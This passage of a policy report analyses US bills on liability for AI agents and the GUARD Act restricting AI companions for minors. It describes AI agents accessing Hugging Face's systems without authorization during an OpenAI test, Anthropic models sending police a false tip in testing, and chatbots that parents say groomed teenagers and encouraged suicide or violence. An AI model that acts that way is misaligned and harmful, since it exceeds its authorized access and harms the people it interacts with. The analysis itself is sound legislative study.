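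Among the other witnesses, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, put the chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. The companies would then have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger, he said in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

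Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, most directly addressed Hawley's question about liability. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached. But hacking law usually requires proof of human intent. Ohm argued that state negligence and product liability laws, along with the federal ban on unfair business practices, could already apply, but that new legislation would be clearer. He also recommended strict liability when an agent's attack causes serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

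Hawley described his position on liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". He also rejected an antitrust exemption that he said AI companies wanted, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Some other Republicans were more concerned about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents operate unchecked, since it tightly restricts the internet. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting and harm to children.

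### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable under the bill if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to use reasonable safeguards against it. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause damage or loss. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

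This is narrower than Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill even if its agent shut down a hospital. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is closer to the slogan because it would make developers pay even when they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes her aim as making it easier for third parties to sue.

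The wording of the Hawley–Murphy bill matters most for the criminal penalties. Hawley spoke of punishing "reckless" design, which normally means the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. "Should have known" is a lower standard, close to negligence, and would be a harsh basis for a prison sentence. Congress could reasonably keep the lower standard for lawsuits and require recklessness for crimes.

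Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to do so. Both senators' press releases, which Targeted News Service carried, use the word "announced". The sponsors' own wording is better evidence, but it is unclear whether they have formally introduced the bill since then.

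### Applying the laws to the Hugging Face incident

A prosecutor who charged OpenAI under the current hacking law would have to prove that, at the time of the access, the company knew the facts that made it unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson (2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*) that he would not pursue such a charge under that law. The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju argued that after several incidents, no company can say it did not know its agents might access systems without authorization.

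Kajunju's argument works better for future cases than for this one, which came early. Even then, knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that they are inside a particular company's network. Hugging Face could also bring a civil claim under the same law, but it would have to prove that OpenAI violated it, which raises the problem of intent again.

A negligence claim under state law looks more promising. Hugging Face would need to show that it suffered a loss and that OpenAI's containment was careless, though many states restrict negligence claims when the loss is purely financial. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under a different state law, California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order, rather than money, to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission.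 OpenAI says the case has no merit.

Hawley's earlier bills would add little. Section 230 concerns other people's content, so it seems unlikely to protect a company from a claim over hacking. S. 2367 might help if the agents had copied personal data, because it does not require proof of intent. Each person affected could then seek at least $1,000 if a court agreed that OpenAI had collected the data through its agents.

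The AI LEAD Act fits this case poorly. Its rules on defects depend on a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, but these agents were in an internal test. If OpenAI had not yet released the model, the rules might not apply at all. The bill also says it covers harm to businesses, but its list of who can sue leaves out companies, so Hugging Face might have to rely on an attorney general to take up its case. Congress could fix both problems with small changes to the bill's wording.

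The AI Agent Accountability Act fits this case best. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, and it would struggle to deny knowing that they might be able to hack, since it was testing that ability. The case would depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so prosecutors could use the new offenses only for incidents that occur after the act takes effect.

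### Cost, overlap and causation

Small developers have good reason to worry about the AI LEAD Act. Its liability rules make no exception for small companies, and a start-up could not limit its liability by contract, which software companies routinely do. But the bill protects small businesses that use AI rather than develop it, and a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by somebody else's modifications.

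However, the rule that makes deployers pay when a developer is bankrupt would put start-ups at a disadvantage. A cautious clinic would sooner buy its chatbot from Google or Microsoft than from a new company that is more likely to go bankrupt. Congress could reduce this problem by letting small developers meet the requirement with insurance.

Another objection is that the bills duplicate existing law. Altman made this point in 2023, and Ohm's praise for the flexibility of the common law partly supports it. Much of the AI LEAD Act repeats ordinary product liability law, but it would also settle whether AI counts as a product and stop companies from using their terms of service to escape liability, which would save plaintiffs years of argument over both. It would do less to provide the predictability promised in its findings, because companies would still face any stronger rules that states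 adopted.

Causation is the hardest problem, especially with chatbots. A teenager's death may have many causes, and lawyers may struggle to show that one product's design was decisive. The AI LEAD Act lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances when the accident is a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This inference would help if an AI agent deleted a company's files, but much less if a chatbot talked for months with someone who was already depressed.

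People suing under S. 2367 would have difficulty showing that a company used their data, since developers often keep their training data secret. The 2023 framework would have required developers to disclose it, but S. 2367 does not. Hacking victims may not know that an AI agent was involved. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public. A duty to report them would make all of these liability bills more useful.

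### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The White House also favors liability but wants to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agrees, and that Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

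On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

Bessent's principle sounds like Hawley's, but they disagree about whether current law already achieves it, and Hawley has the better case. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be criminal for a person, yet "no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports. It is also unsettled how courts would divide the blame between a developer and the customer who instructed the agent. The administration could answer that courts will work this out, as they have with earlier technologies, but that could take years.

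Most law on negligence and defective products is state law. If Congress passed the national standard the White House wants and overrode state rules too broadly, it could block the lawsuits Bessent is counting on. An explicit exception for ordinary injury claims would prevent that.

Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer with $10 billion in assets has little more to lose from causing $1 trillion in damage than from causing $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters. Even a well-designed liability law would need to be combined with testing before release to address them.

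## Chatbots and minors

Hawley's GUARD Act is meant to prevent some harm to children by keeping minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship, romance or another emotional relationship. A liability law, by contrast, can compensate a family only after a child has been harmed. The GUARD Act has advanced further in the Senate than his bills on testing and liability, though he had to rewrite much of it in the process.

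### The Meta inquiry and the parents' testimony

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to demand drafts of the rules, a list of the products they governed and the names of the people responsible.

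Three parents testified before Hawley's crime subcommittee on 16 September, at the hearing where Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act. *Hawley champions GUARD Act* (Koch, 2026) gives their accounts. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that play invented characters on Character.AI. Garcia said the chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" him. She said one had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist and had encouraged him to "come home" to it when he confided suicidal thoughts.

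Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died in April 2025. His family said he started using ChatGPT for homework, and that over several months it became his confidant and then a "suicide coach". They said Adam wanted to leave a sign that would make his parents step in, and the chatbot advised him not to. Mandi Furniss said her teenage son became paranoid and homicidal after chatbots drew him into sexual role-play and turned him against his family. She said one told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to their limits on his screen time, and that he later needed residential treatment.

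These accounts are testimony from a Senate hearing, which does not test causation as a trial would. Garcia's son talked to characters on a companion service, while Raine's son used a general assistant, which a ban on companions might not cover.

### What the GUARD Act would require

Hawley introduced S. 3062, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), on 28 October 2025. He rewrote the whole bill for the committee's markup in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The committee sent essentially that version to the full Senate as the *GUARD Act* (2026).

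Both versions of the bill define a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and adapts its replies to that input, where the developer has not fully determined the replies in advance. The bill exempts programs that give only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose, such as a bank's help tool that discusses only accounts.

The introduced version defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and whose design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The committee version is narrower. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user, and it must also do at least one of the following:

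- show persistent affection or attachment toward the user, or engage in interactions that involve the user's "emotional disclosures"
- keep up a persistent identity or character and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

A company that offers an AI companion would have to require every user to open an account and prove they are an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could check a government identity document or use age information that a bank, app store or operating system had already taken from one. It could hire an outside firm to check ages, but not one based in or closely tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners passed the check, and repeat the checks periodically. They would have to bar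 anyone identified as a minor from using companions, even with a parent's consent.

Some duties would apply to every chatbot and protect adults too. At the start of each conversation, the chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system and that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It would have to repeat the statement about services at regular intervals, and it could never claim to be human or a licensed professional.

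The bill would create two federal crimes, which also cover all chatbots. One concerns chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or erotically describe it to them. The other concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. A prosecutor would have to show that whoever made the chatbot publicly available knew it did this or recklessly disregarded the fact. An isolated failure that surprised the company would probably not meet that standard, but leaving the chatbot unchanged after repeated reports of the same behavior might.

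Hawley's substitute changed the bill in several ways:

| | Introduced, October 2025 | Committee version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual-content crime | The chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | The chatbot actually engages minors or shows them the material |
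| Self-harm and violence crime | Encouraging, promoting or coercing, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| US Attorney General | May issue subpoenas and write regulations | May write regulations, within limits |

The change to the sexual-content crime matters most for companies, since almost any chatbot poses some risk of going wrong. But the narrower wording on suicide might exclude some serious cases. A chatbot that discussed suicide methods with a child, as Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did, has not clearly solicited or induced suicide. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could more easily have argued that it "encouraged" suicide.

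News reports disagree about the fines because the maximum changed. After the committee vote, K-12 Dive and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* both gave the maximum as $100,000, the figure in the bill as introduced. The current maximum is $250,000 for each crime and for each civil violation of the rules on age checks, disclosures and access.

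The bill does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted each child separately, a company that let 1,000 minors use an AI companion without age checks could owe up to $250 million.

The US Attorney General could sue for those civil penalties, but state attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to comply. Families could not sue under the bill, which is odd given Hawley's long-standing support for private lawsuits. They would have to rely on state law, or on the AI LEAD Act if Congress passed it.

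### Homework help and a nightly friend

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a general assistant to explain a chemistry problem. The introduced version would require her to open an account and prove her age, because the assistant is a chatbot. Her access would then depend on whether a court thought the assistant's design facilitated emotional interaction. The committee version would require an age check only if the assistant were a companion, and explaining chemistry does not make it one.

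The definition classifies the chatbot as a whole rather than each conversation. If the same assistant responds warmly when other users tell it about a divorce or a death, it engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures. A court might say that this falls short of simulating an emotional interaction, but a cautious company would not want to test that in court. If the assistant counted as a companion, the 16-year-old could not use it for chemistry either. The company could avoid this by giving everyone who had not proved their age a version that declined to act as a confidant.

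If the same teenager talked every night to a persona called Max that remembered her day, said it had missed her and claimed to be her friend, Max would be a companion under both versions. The company would have to block her from using Max, even if it told her that Max is an AI system and her parents gave permission.

A teenager might still get access to a companion chatbot with her mother's credit card. A company must exclude a user when its age check "determines that an individual is a minor", so a company with a reasonable process would probably not break that rule if she fooled it. The ban would make companions harder for teenagers to reach, but some would still get through.

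### Free speech

In a letter a week before the committee vote, the internet trade association NetChoice (2026) predicted that courts would strike the bill down. It cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a ban on selling violent video games to minors and confirmed that young people have free-speech rights. The Court allowed compulsory age checks on pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but NetChoice argued that this ruling was narrow because the law already keeps pornography from minors. Most of what a companion chatbot might say to a teenager is lawful. NetChoice has won permanent injunctions against age-verification laws in Ohio, Arkansas and Louisiana. The R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* also called the introduced version unconstitutional.

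Blumenthal expected this argument. According to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, he told the committee that lobbyists would invoke the First Amendment to "mislead and confuse" senators, and urged his colleagues to listen to the parents instead. That appeal may persuade senators, but it will not help in court. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute offered a legal answer, telling Medill News Service that companies have a weaker speech interest in a chatbot's output than in a social media feed. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

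Thayer's argument deals more with the company's rights than with teenagers' own right to receive lawful speech, which was central to *Brown*. The ban on companions is therefore at real risk of being struck down. The new crimes look safer because they concern sexual material for minors and the solicitation of suicide or violence. Hawley's substitute also added a clause that would preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down one part.

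### Age checks and privacy

To exclude minors, a company has to check adults' ages too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that millions of Americans lack current identity documents or accounts at major banks, and that others will give up a service rather than link their identity to it. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill News Service that age checks become identity checks, which could deter political dissidents or people with sensitive medical questions. NetChoice warned that the stored data would attract criminals and that repeated checks would give them more opportunities.

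Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, backed the bill in committee but said the privacy and security of age checks was an area "we can fine tune".

The sponsors responded mostly through the bill's text, which would let companies collect only the data they need, require them to encrypt it in transit, and bar them from selling it or keeping it longer than reasonably necessary. Hawley's substitute also removed the age check for ordinary chatbots, so much of Huddleston's medical example no longer applies. A company could accept an age signal from an app store, so it might never see an identity document itself.

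Some of the criticism goes too far. NetChoice wrote that government officials would sift through the data, but the bill doesn't require anyone to send it to them. The Record reported that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion, but the bill requires only periodic checks. However, the bill doesn't define "periodically", and it lets companies keep data for as long as they need it to "maintain compliance", which a cautious lawyer could read as years. A fixed deadline for deletion would be a simple improvement.

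### How many chatbots count as companions

EFF argued that the bill as introduced could cover search engines' AI summaries, research tools and customer-service chatbots. NetChoice said that customers of an airline or fast-food restaurant, for example, would have to prove their age to use a website with a chat feature. These were fair criticisms of that version, although its exemption for narrow tools would have protected some of those businesses.

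The sponsors narrowed the bill, largely conceding that its definition had been too broad. EFF acknowledged that the new definition addressed some of its broadest concerns, but still worried that a customer-service chatbot might count as a companion if it recognized frustration and responded kindly. That seems unlikely for a brief complaint about a lost suitcase. General assistants are a harder case because people do confide in them, and the phrase about emotional disclosures leaves it unclear whether they are covered. Congress could require a persistent pattern of such conversations, as the bill already does for displays of affection.

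Uncertainty is riskier for developers when the fines are large. EFF expects small developers to block young users or disable conversational features rather than risk $250,000 per violation. It slightly overstated the danger by saying state officials could impose these fines, since the states could seek only court orders.

### Useful tools and parental choice

Other critics think the ban would take something valuable from teenagers. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, says companions can act as tutors, coaches and therapists, and let young people practice social skills under less pressure. It also says, without giving figures, that most young people use companions as tools and do not mistake them for friends. EFF gives the hypothetical example of a parent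 on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

Ted Cruz raised a similar concern immediately after voting for the bill, citing the Alpha School in Texas, which teaches with AI. Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress, a group that opposed the bill, feared that a generation would grow up without the skills to use such tools.

Hawley replies that his bill does not ban chatbots for children, and the committee version supports him. Under it, a school could use an AI math tutor as long as the tutor did not also behave like a companion. This answers most of what Cruz and Hizkias said. But it does not help isolated teenagers who benefit from talking to a persona, and the bill treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old the same way.

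ITIF would rather have parents decide. Hawley told Koch that the bereaved families were "all engaged parents" and that people unfairly blamed them for what the companies had done. He has a point, because parents can't supervise a relationship that their child keeps secret. Still, this is a better argument for a strict default than for a ban that applies even when a parent knows about the companion and approves of it. Congress could allow parental consent for older teenagers and keep the criminal penalties for everyone.

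### From committee to the Senate calendar

Hawley launched the bill alongside parents and four co-sponsors, Blumenthal, Katie Britt of Alabama, Warner and Murphy (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The official text lists a fifth, Mark Kelly of Arizona, though Hawley's office later included him among the new co-sponsors it announced on 10 December, with Tom Cotton, Ruben Gallego, Maggie Hassan, James Lankford, Mike Lee and Peter Welch (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, 2025). By May 2026 the bill had 19 co-sponsors (13 Democrats and six Republicans), including Blackburn, who had already put the bill into her own draft AI legislation.

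The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026. Medill News Service dates the vote to 29 April, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026) confirms that the committee met on the 30th. Hawley said the bill had survived a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The vote was unanimous even though Cruz and Padilla both wanted changes, which shows how hard it is to oppose a child-safety bill with the families in the room.

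On the same day, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* lists it as H.R. 8623 and shows that the House referred it to the Judiciary and the Energy and Commerce committees.

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, formally reported the Senate bill on 11 May, and it went onto the Senate calendar as number 406, which made it eligible for a floor vote but did not schedule one. Hawley had already demanded that Thune bring it up immediately and threatened to force the issue, and Britt had asked the leaders of both parties to help. The bill still had not received a floor vote at the end of June, according to ITIF, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since.

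### Rival bills

Days before the markup, Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act, which gives parents a larger role. Families who said chatbots had harmed their children then wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees asking for strict protections, as Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported.

The GUARD Act's critics also opposed the CHATBOT Act, which would leave the decision to parents. NetChoice objected that it would require identity checks and documents to prove that an adult is the child's parent. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) opposed it in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Parental consent may well require more personal data than a ban does, because a company needs some way of knowing who the parent is.

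Two more bipartisan bills followed. In June 2026, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act. It would require chatbot providers to prioritize child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed a bill to require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Their bill would prohibit much of the conduct the parents had described without barring teenagers from all AI companions.

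ITIF prefers this general approach. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. She also warns that state legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, which could subject companies to different rules in different states. The GUARD Act would not prevent this because it would keep any state law at least as protective as its own rules.

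On 29 June the House overwhelmingly passed its own package of online child-safety measures, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the package "toothless" and that in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots. With several bills now available, senators can more easily support protecting children from chatbots without voting for Hawley's bill.
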